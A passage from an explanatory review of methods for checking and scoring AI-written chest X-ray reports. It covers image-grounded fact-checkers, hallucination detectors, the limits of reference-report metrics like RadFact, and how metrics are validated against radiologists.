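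These box scores need a set of reference boxes, which take a lot of work to produce and are not very exact. For *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024), 14 radiologists checked 4,000 abnormal studies, and two of them independently boxed each abnormal finding in the studies that passed. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two sets of boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Its median between the two radiologists was 0.53. Two boxes of equal size with that score share about 70% of their area, so a model can miss a good part of one radiologist's box and still do as well as another radiologist. Of the abnormal findings, 11.7% had no box, often because the finding was diffuse, like thinning of the bones. Normal findings have no boxes either.

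Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a model that doesn't need reference boxes when it runs. It takes the X-ray and one finding from the draft, and returns a label (real or fake) and a box. A program then compares both with the finding and location stated in the draft. For training, they took findings from radiologists' reports and made about 27 million fakes by reversing the finding, moving it to another place, or substituting a different one.

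On four datasets, the model's verdicts were right 90% to 94% of the time, and the average overlap with the reference boxes was 0.49 to 0.57, about the same as the overlap between the radiologists who annotated PadChest-GR. High accuracy is easier to reach here because fakes greatly outnumber real findings. If the test portions have the same mix as the full datasets, calling every finding fake would be right about 73% of the time on VinDr-CXR, where the model scored 90%, and 92% on MS-CXR, where it scored 94%.

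Mahmood and colleagues also applied the model to drafts from seven report generators. They report a concordance of 0.997 between its error scores and scores computed from the reference annotations, where 1 means the two are identical. But each score is an average over all of a generator's images. A model that overstated the errors in half of the drafts and understated them in the other half could produce the same averages, so the concordance doesn't show that the model can identify the bad drafts. The model also doesn't check for omissions or wrong severity.

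### Measuring the image

Stated measurements are easier to check, because a program can repeat them. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for breathing tubes, which account for an average of 78% of the measurements in model-written chest X-ray reports. The tip of the tube should sit 3 to 7 cm above the fork of the windpipe.

FactCheXcker checks a draft report against the X-ray. If the draft mentions a tube, a language model writes a query such as "measure the distance between the endotracheal tube and the carina", then a short program to answer it. The program uses one image model to confirm that a tube is present and another to locate its tip and the carina, where the windpipe forks. It then converts the distance between them from pixels to centimetres. The system corrects the sentence or, if it finds no tube, deletes it. In one example, it changed the distance from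 6 cm to about 4 cm.

Across 11 report generators, the average error fell from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm. Some of this improvement probably comes from drafts that mentioned a tube without giving a distance, since Heiman and colleagues counted a missing distance as zero. The error of one generator, RadFM, rose from 0.65 to 1.04 cm. The locating tool itself has an average error of 0.94 cm, so it can easily make a more accurate measurement worse.

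Radiologists reviewed 20 failures. In 12 of them the tool had picked the wrong tube, in 7 haze hid the fork, and in 1 the image was rotated. The system also does nothing about tubes the draft doesn't mention. Running it on every X-ray found more of these tubes but also added many false ones, because the detector finds 99% of tubes and only 57% of its detections are correct.

### Using the generator's own uncertainty

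Two other methods get their evidence from the model that wrote the draft. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) has the generator write ten more reports on the same X-ray at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the draft. For MedVersa, one of the two generators tested, RadFlag flags a sentence if fewer than six do. In the running example, if "Cardiomegaly" appeared in only three of the ten reports, RadFlag would flag it.

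Of the MedVersa sentences that RadFlag flagged, 73% were hallucinations, defined here as sentences that the reference report didn't fully support. But RadFlag flagged only 28% of all hallucinations. Deleting every flagged sentence would have lowered the share of hallucinated sentences from about 37% to 31%. RadFlag works better for choosing which drafts need attention. Drafts with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 hallucinations, while the rest averaged 1.9. It was weak on statements about the pleura, the lining of the lungs, where it flagged nine hallucinated sentences and seven correct ones.

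Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model is less consistent when it is wrong. A generator that mistakes the same shadow for an effusion every time will produce ten reports that agree. GPT-4 also both flags and labels hallucinations, so its mistakes may inflate the results. Its labels matched clinicians' labels for 84% of 547 sentences.

ReXTrust uses the generator's internal activity instead of its repeated answers. As the generator, MedVersa, writes each token, one of its middle layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to turn the lists for one statement into a risk score between 0 and 1. Its AUROC was 0.875, meaning it gave a hallucinated statement a higher risk score than a sound one about seven times in eight. RadFlag's AUROC on the same statements was 0.800.

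ReXTrust needs access to the generator's internals, which commercial vendors rarely give, and must be retrained for each generator. Even among the statements with the highest and lowest risk scores, its F1 was 0.84 for pleural effusion but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes, and mistakes about either of the last two can be dangerous. GPT-4o produced the training labels by comparing each statement with the reference report, so ReXTrust learned to predict disagreement with a radiologist. It could therefore give a high risk score to a statement that correctly reports a fracture of a kind that radiologists often leave out.

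### VLScore: the image and the reference together

VLScore still needs a reference report but adds the image to the comparison. Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, use a model called LIMITR, which converts X-rays and reports into points in the same space and places matching ones close together. The image i, the draft g and the reference r form a triangle, and

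area = ½ × |i − g| × |i − r| × sin θ

score = max(1 − area / C, 0)

where θ is the angle at the image's corner and C is a constant that brings the score into the range from 0 to 1. A small triangle gives a high score.

In tests with edited reports, deleting a sentence about an abnormality lowered the average score to 0.69, while deleting an unimportant sentence lowered it only to 0.84. BLEU and ROUGE-L scores hardly differed between the two deletions. Changing a single word so that the report named the wrong location lowered the score to 0.72.

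On ReXVal, VLScore's Kendall correlation with the radiologists' error counts was 0.718, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph F1. VLScore's result can't be compared directly with RadRef's 0.353 on the same data, because Dawidowicz and colleagues ranked all 200 candidates together, while Schwartz and colleagues ranked candidates only against others for the same X-ray. The test also suits LIMITR unusually well, because ReXVal's candidates are reports about other patients and LIMITR was trained to tell a patient's own report from other patients' reports. When other embedding models replaced LIMITR, the correlation ranged from 0.526 to 0.698.

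The triangle measure is also flawed because a bad draft can score well. If the reference lies very close to the image, |i − r| is nearly zero, so the area is nearly zero for any draft, good or bad. A draft far from both the image and the reference also gets a near-perfect score if it lies on the line through them.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

The main objection to all of this is that the checker is usually another image model, with weaknesses of its own.

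| Method | Source of its evidence about the image | Needs a reference when it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| RadRef | MedGemma-27B and RadVLM-7B | No |
| RadFact's box scores | Boxes drawn by radiologists | Yes |
| Mahmood and colleagues' model | A model trained on real and fake findings | No |
| FactCheXcker | Tube and windpipe detectors | No |
| RadFlag | More drafts from the generator | No |
| ReXTrust | The generator's internal activity | No |
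| VLScore | An image-and-report embedding model | Yes |

A fold of skin on an X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). If a generator mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, a checker trained on similar images may well accept the error. Suppose 20 of every 100 statements from a generator are false, and a checker accepts 10% of false statements on an ordinary test. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the checker would accept two of the 20. If it fails on the same images as the generator, it might accept 14, and the ordinary test would not reveal this.

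When Schwartz and colleagues replaced RadRef's checker, MedGemma-27B, with the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement with radiologists on ReXVal fell from 73.1% to 43.3%, which is worse than chance. For findings that the candidate report asserted and the reference report denied, the smaller model's average belief was 0.75, compared with 0.30 for the larger one. The candidate reports were written by radiologists about other patients, so the smaller model was misreading the X-rays. Researchers also use MedGemma-4B to write reports, and it would presumably be even more likely to miss errors in reports it wrote itself.

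One way to check a statement against the image is to use a different kind of model from the one that wrote it. In *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) trained a conventional image classifier to recognise the 14 CheXpert labels. Their system splits a draft into claims, has a language model write code that compares the claims with the classifier's output, and rewrites the draft without the claims that fail. On 4,145 X-rays, it raised the overall label precision of MedGemma-4B's drafts from 19.2% to 46.8%. Much of that gain came from the "no finding" label, which makes up more than half of the positive labels in the test set. For two important abnormalities, the gain in precision came with a clear trade-off.

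| Finding | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 17.6% | 37.6% | 44.1% | 22.3% |
| Pneumothorax | 8.5% | 34.9% | 31.7% | 14.9% |

The test set has 101 pneumothoraces according to the radiologists' reports. The percentages imply that the original drafts correctly reported about 32 of them and falsely reported roughly 345 others. After the check, about 15 correct reports and 28 false ones remained. Removing more than 300 false alarms is a large improvement, but losing 17 real pneumothoraces is a serious problem if nobody reviews the deletions. Flagging doubtful sentences and leaving them in the draft for the radiologist to decide would be safer. The test also favored the classifier, which was trained on the same kind of report-derived labels that Guo and colleagues used for scoring.

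A separate checker isn't necessarily more accurate. Hardy and colleagues also tested UNIHD, a general method that gathers evidence with independent image tools, and its AUROC was only 0.657, well below ReXTrust's. They adapted UNIHD to radiology themselves and acknowledge that a more careful adaptation might do better. Adding RadFlag to ReXTrust raised the AUROC only from 0.875 to 0.882, perhaps because both methods depend on what the same generator extracted from the image.

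The objection is easier to answer for narrow tools. Anyone can test FactCheXcker's locating tool against distances measured by a radiologist, and it is typically off by about a centimetre. A model that judges 69 findings, some of them rare, is harder to test. Schwartz and colleagues recommend validating the image model for each new setting. For false findings, radiologists would need to read the images, because reference reports also omit findings.

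An accurate box doesn't show that a finding is correct. In the running example, a model could write "Cardiomegaly" and draw an accurate box around the heart even though the heart is normal. The box shows that the model has located the heart, which is much easier than judging its size. Bannur and colleagues see boxes mainly as a help to the person who checks the draft, and boxes can serve that purpose without proving the finding. A radiologist who sees the box can compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest in a few seconds. "No pleural effusion" comes without a box, so the radiologist has to search both lungs to discover that it is wrong.

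## Why can a correct statement count as unsupported?

MAIRA-2's scores on RadFact look poor. In 2024, Bannur and colleagues reported a logical precision of 57% and a logical recall of 49% on PadChest, and 71% and 68% on IU-Xray, which they did not use to train the model. Read literally, a precision of 57% means that more than four in ten of the model's statements were wrong.

Newer models score higher, but still far below 100%. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a successor that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed from about 3.1 million Mayo studies.

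| Model | Reference reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 (2024) | PadChest | 57% | 49% |
| MAIRA-2 | IU-Xray | 71% | 68% |
| MAIRA-2 | MIMIC-CXR | 53% | 48% |
| MAIRA-2 | Mayo Clinic | 49% | 48% |
| MAIRA-X (2025) | MIMIC-CXR | 61% | 55% |
| MAIRA-X | Mayo Clinic | 67% | 59% |

The two models' MIMIC-CXR scores aren't strictly comparable, because Bannur and colleagues used Llama 3 as the judge and Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o. On the Mayo reports, Sharma and colleagues attribute MAIRA-2's low score to poor generalisation to a new institution. That is plausible, but MAIRA-2 had also never learned how Mayo radiologists write. Its ROUGE-L against their reports was 15.7, compared with 39.0 for MAIRA-X. Some of the 18-point gap in precision may therefore come from differences in writing style rather than mistakes about the X-rays.

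### What a precision of 57% can mean

Three quantities determine the observed precision of a set of drafts:

- v is the share of their statements that are true of the image.
- m is the share of the true statements that the reference also supports.
- f is the share of the false statements that the reference wrongly supports.

Then

observed precision = v × m + (1 − v) × f

Suppose 90% of a model's statements are true, and the references support 65% of the true ones and none of the false ones. The observed precision is 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585, close to MAIRA-2's score on PadChest. A radiologist whose statements were true 97% of the time would score only 0.63 if the references supported the same share of the true ones.

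Without knowing m, nobody can work back from the score to the truth. If f is 0, an observed precision of 0.57 fits any v from 0.57 to 1:

| If the references support this share of true statements (m) | then this share of statements is true (v) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.57 | 1.00 |

In the running example, two of the draft's four statements are true, "No pneumothorax" and "Old right rib fracture", so v is 0.50. The reference supports only the first, so m is also 0.50. It supports neither false statement, so f is 0 and precision is 0.25. If the radiologist had added "old right rib fracture" to the reference, m would be 1 and precision would be 0.50, even though the draft and the X-ray would be unchanged.

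RadFact's treatment of the fracture is deliberate. One worked example in the judge's prompt pairs a reference describing clear lungs, an unremarkable heart and no effusions with the statement that there is wear throughout the spine. The correct answer is "not entailment", although many radiologists wouldn't mention an older patient's worn spine.

A radiologist who has the image can estimate v by checking only the statements that the reference doesn't support. If P is the observed precision, u is the share of unsupported statements that turn out to be true, and f is 0, then

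v = P + (1 − P) × u

On GR-Bench, P was 0.74, and the radiologist who reviewed twenty of MAIRA-2's drafts accepted 91% of the sentences. Together, these figures put u at about two-thirds, so most of the statements RadFact marked as unsupported would have been acceptable. The estimate is rough, partly because the radiologist also read the reference after checking the image, which may have influenced the verdicts.

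### Reference reports with errors and gaps

Some references are wrong. In the CLARITY study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues, two radiologists judged MIMIC-CXR reports against the X-rays and found 30 of the 97 original reports (31%) inadmissible. The originals still did better than MedGemma's drafts, of which only 39.4% passed, but references that fail nearly a third of the time are a poor standard for judging other reports. The radiologists graded only the findings section, so an original could have failed for omitting something stated in its impression.

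Other reviews found faults in radiologists' own reports. Sharma and colleagues had nine radiologists check 600 Mayo studies, with three reviewing each study, without telling them which reports came from a model. The reviewers marked at least one error in 15.4% of the original reports. Mall and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology in which reviewers rated radiologists' reports clinically acceptable only 79.6% of the time.

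These are failure rates for whole reports, and the rates for single statements are much lower. CLARITY has 12 topics, so if each had an independent 3% chance of a relevant error or omission, 31% of reports would fail. The Mayo reviewers found no error in 97.7% of the original reports' sentences. Outright mistakes in the references are therefore too rare to explain why a model's precision is 57% or 67%. Most of the shortfall must come from false statements in the drafts or from true ones that the radiologist chose not to write. CLARITY doesn't penalize an omission that the reader considers irrelevant, but RadFact does.

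Label scores have the same weakness, because CheXbert's labels record what the radiologist wrote, not what is visible. In the running example, the fracture label is blank for the report and positive for the image. Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared drafts' label F1 with the verdicts of radiologists who had looked at the images, averaging over the ten drafts for each X-ray. The rank correlation was −0.13, which was indistinguishable from zero. Missing and mistaken labels probably explain only part of this weak correlation, because CLARITY also depends on whether an error matters, and label F1 does not.

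### Same findings, different report

*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reporting habits by changing the references and leaving the drafts as they were. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote each reference in up to 12 ways, for example by condensing the normal findings, grouping findings under headings or using near-synonyms. In a separate step, o3 checked the rewrites and rejected those that changed the clinical meaning. Thirteen radiologists then compared 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged 89% of the pairs equivalent and found a major discrepancy in only six pairs.

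In one case, a draft by CheXagent missed a granuloma (a small scar-like nodule) in the left lung but correctly reported several normal findings. Its GREEN score against the original reference was 0.833, from five matched findings and one significant error. The rewritten reference kept the granuloma but summarised the normal findings in more general terms. GREEN then counted no matches, and the score fell to 0 even though the draft was as accurate about the patient as before.

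Such habits favour some models over others. One rewrite replaced separate remarks on the heart and the mediastinum with one phrase such as "normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". On ReXGradient-160K, MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in about 60% of its drafts and MedGemma-4B in fewer than 1%. After the rewrite, MedVersa's average RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma-4B's worsened by 0.13.

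Such shifts can change which model ranks higher. Against the original MIMIC-CXR references, the model Libra scored significantly better on RadCliQ than another model, CheXOne. Libra kept that lead under only two of the 12 rewrites, while the models tied under four and CheXOne was significantly better under six. CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings, varied least of the five metrics that Jeong and colleagues examined most closely. They didn't test RadFact.

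Researchers sometimes edit the references to limit the problem. About 10% of the findings sections in the Mayo collection had four words or fewer, nearly all for normal X-rays. Sharma and colleagues replaced them with a standard text that says the lungs are clear, the heart and mediastinum are normal, and there is no pneumothorax or effusion. This is sensible, but a draft with the same four normal statements might be judged unsupported against the radiologist's original few words and fully supported against the replacement.

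### Six hospitals, seven metrics

In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics work on reports written in the styles of different hospitals. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, and the German ones had been machine-translated, which left odd words such as "ateal".

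GPT-4 rewrote each of the 240 reports in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then changed a few lines of the rewrite to produce a draft with errors. Seven metrics scored each draft twice, once against the hospital's original and once against the rewrite. The draft's errors were the same in both comparisons, so a metric that ignores style should give the same score both times.

BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1 and the two versions of RadCliQ all gave significantly better scores against the rewritten version at every hospital. The seventh metric, FineRadScore with GPT-4, which lists line-by-line corrections, showed no significant difference at any hospital.

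The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of style. GPT-4 was instructed to leave most lines of the rewritten report unchanged, so the metrics compared near-copies. Two reports by different authors in the same house style would share much less text. In addition, a clinician checked only ten of the rewritten reports for changes in content.

Two physicians counted the errors in the drafts, and Banerjee and colleagues compared each metric's ranking of the drafts with those counts. With the original references, the rank correlation between FineRadScore and the physicians' counts ranged from 0.34 in Germany to 0.60 in Saudi Arabia. Rewriting the references raised the correlation at five hospitals, most of all in Germany, where it reached 0.69. In Saudi Arabia it fell to 0.52. With either kind of reference, each of the other six metrics had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals.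 The exact figures are uncertain because each hospital had only 40 reports, most of them checked by one physician.

FineRadScore's result suggests that a strong language model can interpret reports correctly despite abbreviations and awkward translation. The granuloma case shows a limit, though it comes from GREEN, which uses a much smaller model. No judge can recover a finding that the reference leaves out.

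### Hedges, earlier scans and doubtful findings

Radiologists often express doubt, and a doubtful statement in the reference doesn't strictly entail a definite one in the draft. For example, "possible small left effusion" doesn't entail "small left effusion", even if the fluid is there. One of the Taiwanese reports in *ReXamine-Global* says that a tumour can't be ruled out. That entails neither "tumour" nor "no tumour", so a draft that includes either statement will be unsupported, although one of the two must be true. The problem also arises when a reader has the image. The radiologist who reviewed MAIRA-2's drafts changed "small left pleural effusion" to an effusion "and/or thickening" of the pleura, because the two can look alike.

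Reports that refer back to earlier scans cause a different kind of mismatch. Some Mayo reports contained little more than "stable exam" or "no change", and Sharma and colleagues removed them from the collection. Such reports don't repeat the findings from the previous report, so a draft could list all the patient's old findings correctly and still find no support for them in the newer report.

Among MIMIC-CXR test cases with an earlier study, 92% of the reference reports mention a comparison. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier study and the comparison section from MAIRA-2 at test time, its precision on these cases fell from 52.6% to 45.5%. Part of the drop is a real loss of accuracy, since the earlier X-ray helps interpret the current one. The rest may come from statements that are correct about the current X-ray but don't match a reference written by someone who had also seen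 the earlier one.

Conversely, the patient's record can lend support to a statement that the image can't justify. In one draft, MAIRA-2 wrote that there was evidence of cholecystectomy (gallbladder removal). The reviewer changed this to "prior abdominal surgery" because surgical clips don't show which operation the patient had. A radiologist who knew the patient's history could have correctly written "cholecystectomy", and RadFact would then have marked the model's statement as supported.

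Radiologists may not agree on what is true when findings are subtle. Of the 671 sentence corrections and added omissions that Sharma and colleagues analysed, 553 (82%) came from only one of the three reviewers. One original report described no consolidation and an unremarkable heart. The first reviewer saw an opacity low in the right lung, the second saw one behind the heart and considered the heart enlarged, and the third changed nothing. In another original report, one reviewer added a healed fracture of the upper arm, another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third again changed nothing. The healed fracture is a real example of the problem that the rib fracture illustrates in the running example. Whether a model gets credit for mentioning it depends on which radiologist wrote the reference.

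### What would a second radiologist score?

A precision of 67% would be much easier to interpret beside the score of a second radiologist who reported the same X-rays without seeing the first report. If that radiologist also scored 67%, the model would be as close to the reference as a colleague is, whereas a score of 85% would mean the model was well behind. Such measurements are hard to find. Most studies that involve a second radiologist ask for corrections to an existing report, which is quicker than writing a new one but doesn't measure how closely two independently written reports agree.

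An early example is *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), which evaluated the model Flamingo-CXR. Sixteen radiologists in India, none of whom had written the original reports, reviewed both the originals and the model's versions. Two radiologists read each report. They corrected errors and chose between the two versions but didn't write their own reports.

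Sharma and colleagues also calculated RadFact scores from the corrections. The table gives the results for the 300 studies they chose to resemble the hospital's normal mix of patients.

| Text being scored | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X's draft | The original report | 69.8% | 62.9% |
| MAIRA-X's draft | The same draft after a radiologist's corrections | 98.3% | 95.7% |
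| The original report | The same report after a radiologist's corrections | 98.7% | 96.8% |

The scores against corrected texts are high largely because the reviewers started from the text under test and had instructions not to make changes of style. A radiologist writing from scratch would choose different findings and words, and would almost certainly score well below 98.7%.

Even so, the 28.5-point difference between MAIRA-X's two precision scores is informative, because both scores are for the same drafts. If v were 98.3%, m would be 0.698 / 0.983, or about 0.71. The real v is probably lower, since a reviewer can overlook an error in a plausible draft, and a lower v means a higher m. At a v of 0.90, for example, m would be 0.78.

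m depends on what the writer chooses to mention as well as on the references, so this m may not hold for the second radiologist. If it did, a v of 0.97 and an m of 0.71 would give a score of 0.69, almost the same as MAIRA-X's. But a model trained on a hospital's reports has learned what its radiologists usually mention, while a radiologist from elsewhere has not. Suppose the visiting radiologist has a v of 0.97 and an m of 0.65, and the model has a v of 0.85 and an m of 0.80. The radiologist scores 0.63 and the model 0.68, even though the model makes five times as many false statements.

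A proper baseline would therefore need several radiologists, including some from the same hospital, to write independent reports using the same earlier scans and clinical information. Jeong and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that requires less work: score each draft against several equivalent versions of the reference and publish the spread of scores. Because every version comes from the same report, the spread shows how much of a result depends on style, but not how much depends on the first radiologist's choice of findings.

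### False statements and shared errors

Even when the reference is incomplete, an unsupported statement may be false. A developer who sees a precision of 57% and assumes that m is 0.65 will conclude that 88% of the statements are true, but that figure depends on the assumed value of m. The same precision is also consistent with a model that gets 43% of its statements wrong. In the CLARITY study, most drafts failed even though the readers could ignore unimportant omissions.

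The true share, v, can also be lower than the score, because some false statements may be counted as supported. If this happened to 20% of false statements (f = 0.2), an observed precision of 0.57 would be compatible with a v as low as 0.46. One source of false support is the judge, which may mistakenly credit statements that the reference doesn't support.

A more troubling problem is an error that the model and the radiologist share. Models learn from the same kind of reports that later serve as references, and Sharma and colleagues warn that errors in the original reports limit what a model can learn. If a hospital's radiologists tend to call slightly enlarged hearts normal, a model trained on their reports will probably do so too, and the error will count as supported because it matches the references.

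In the running example, suppose the radiologist had overlooked the small effusion and written "No pleural effusion". The draft makes the same false statement, so the reference would support two of its four statements, and precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. The draft would also score 0.50 if the radiologist had reported the effusion correctly and mentioned the rib fracture.

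## Does agreement with radiologists show that a metric works?

Developers usually validate a metric by showing that it agrees with radiologists. They score every candidate report in one of the annotated sets, then calculate tau_b between the scores and the radiologists' error counts. If higher scores are better, they reverse the sign, so a positive tau_b always means that reports with more errors tend to get worse scores. If the result is close to the tau_b between two radiologists, they often conclude that the metric has reached expert level.

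The table gives results for five sets. The RadEvalX column and the Jev row come from Huang and colleagues. The other figures come from Corbière and colleagues, who computed some themselves and took the rest from earlier papers.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalX, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
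| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | Not given | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
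| Jev | Not given | 0.57 | 0.35 | Not given | Not given |
| Two radiologists | 0.81 | Not given | Not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |

RadMatch comes first in every column. Its developers ran most of the comparisons, but Huang and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, also found that RadMatch matched or beat theirs. The datasets are small, so a gap of less than about 0.1 between two metrics is weak evidence that one is better. For example, GREEN's 0.45 on RadEvalX has a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.56.

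### Why the figures fall outside ReXVal

Every metric does worse on RadEvalExpert than on ReXVal. RadMatch falls from 0.79 to 0.52 and GREEN from 0.63 to 0.18 (0.19 when Huang and colleagues ran it). The two columns count different errors, but this isn't the main reason for the drop, because GREEN's tau_b on RadEvalExpert is also 0.18 when all errors are counted.

ReXVal's candidates are radiologists' reports on other patients, chosen for their similarity to the reference, and they average 1.6 errors each. RadEvalExpert's are drafts that models wrote from images, and they average 4.7. RadEvalExpert also includes findings sections, while ReXVal covers only impressions, but this doesn't explain GREEN's drop, because Corbière and colleagues found a higher tau_b for GREEN on findings (0.28) than on impressions (0.11). Noise in the annotations may also account for some of the drop, but nobody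 can say how much without a figure for how closely RadEvalExpert's radiologists agree.

RadCliQ's fall is simpler to explain, because its developers fitted its weights to the ReXVal annotations. Its 0.61 on ReXVal is therefore partly a test on its own training data.

On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch agrees with radiologists about significant errors slightly more than they agree with each other. This doesn't make it better than a radiologist, because two radiologists with different thresholds for a "significant" error can each agree fairly well with a consistent score and less well with each other. Radiologists are more consistent when all errors are counted, and there RadMatch's agreement is 0.53, compared with 0.69 for a second radiologist.

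A metric can have a high tau_b even if it counts the wrong kind of error. Corbière and colleagues prompted the language model Gemma 4 31B, in a single call, to count the clinically significant errors in each CT report. Its counts had a tau_b of 0.42 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors, close to RadMatch's 0.45. But they also had a tau_b of 0.46 with the radiologists' counts of insignificant errors, compared with only 0.17 for RadMatch's count of significant errors. Gemma had evidently counted nearly all errors, significant or not, since it averaged 2.40 per report, while the radiologists had found 0.77 significant errors and 2.64 errors of any kind.

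### Agreement with radiologists who saw the X-ray

For all of these figures, the radiologists compared only texts. The CLARITY study is a better test of faithfulness, because its radiologists judged MedGemma's drafts against the images. For each of 97 X-rays, Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged each metric over the ten drafts and compared the result with the share of drafts that the radiologists found admissible. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which usually gives larger values than Kendall's on the same data.

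| Metric | Spearman's correlation with admissibility |
|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 |
| RadCliQ | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 |
| RaTEScore | 0.40 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | 0.27 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 |

GREEN's result is encouraging given that the metric relies on imperfect reference reports and never uses the image. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest that GREEN does well because, like CLARITY, it separates errors that matter from errors that don't. CheXbert F1 does not make this distinction. Its failure matters in practice because some earlier methods with statistical guarantees used CheXbert labels to decide which reports were acceptable.

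However, averaging the ten drafts removes the differences between them. The correlation of 0.70 shows that GREEN can identify the X-rays on which MedGemma tends to fail, but not that it can pick the best of ten drafts for one patient. Part of the correlation may come from some X-rays being harder than others.

### How well does counting words do?

Longer reports contain more errors because each extra statement could be wrong, and because patients with many abnormalities tend to have both longer reports and more findings to miss. A program can therefore agree with radiologists by measuring only the report's length.

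Schwartz and colleagues found a tau_b of 0.546 between report length and the radiologists' error counts across all of ReXVal. Corbière and colleagues got 0.59 with the candidate report's word count, higher than for RadFact, RadGraph F1, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEU. The correlation for word count was 0.24 on RadEvalExpert, slightly above those for CRIMSON and GREEN, but only 0.02 on MetricEval-BodyCT, because the three versions of each report were written to similar lengths.

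Huang and colleagues tried a similar baseline that counted all the findings in the candidate and reference reports without checking whether any matched. This count had a tau_b with all errors of 0.288 on RadEvalX and 0.261 on RadEvalExpert. Jev reached 0.573 and 0.398 on the same data, so its judgements add information beyond the number of findings. GREEN beat the count on RadEvalX but not on RadEvalExpert.

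A result like 0.57 on ReXVal should be compared with these baselines, not with zero. A word counter does equally well, so the result is not strong evidence that a metric recognises errors.

### All patients together or one patient at a time

The usual calculation pools all the candidate reports and compares each with all the others, most of which describe different patients. The invented example below has three patients with two drafts each. For each patient, the longer draft is better because it includes a real finding that the shorter one omits.

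| Patient | Draft | Words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest | A1 | 20 | 1 |
| Normal chest | A2 | 30 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | B1 | 45 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | B2 | 55 | 2 |
| Intensive care | C1 | 80 | 6 |
| Intensive care | C2 | 100 | 4 |

Suppose a metric predicts that the longer of any two drafts has more errors. The six drafts make 15 pairs. The metric is right about all 12 pairs from different patients, because the sicker patients have longer reports and more errors, but wrong about all three pairs from the same patient. The pooled tau_b is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.60, which looks respectable, but the tau_b for drafts of the same X-ray is −1.

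Something similar happens with real metrics. Schwartz and colleagues first compared ReXVal candidates only with others for the same X-ray. BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words, put 45.1% of these pairs in the radiologists' order, which is no better than chance. When they pooled candidates across patients, BLEU-4 matched the radiologists' order for 70.7% of pairs. Pooling raised the score of every reference-based metric they tested, by 7 to 26 percentage points, but lowered the score of RadRef, which hardly depends on report length, by 9 points.

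The next table shows the pooled ReXVal figures beside Schwartz and colleagues' figures for the same X-ray. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the second column includes only false findings and omissions.

| Metric | tau_b, all patients pooled | tau_b, same X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.00 |
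| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.13 |

ROUGE-L loses all of its apparent agreement with radiologists. It probably does well in the pooled data because short, normal reports are easy to match almost word for word and also have few errors. The metrics that use language models also lose some agreement, but less.

Pooling can also exaggerate the lead of one good metric over another. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's advantage over CRIMSON on significant errors shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compare only candidates for the same study. In a pooled sample of 200 of these reports, Huang and colleagues found that RadMatch scored 0.45 and Jev 0.32. Among the 69 pairs that described the same examination, RadMatch scored 0.04 and Jev 0.25. This reversal is uncertain because there were only 69 pairs and RadMatch ran at a noisy setting. RadMatch's whole-number counts also often tie, and ties earned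 no credit in this calculation.

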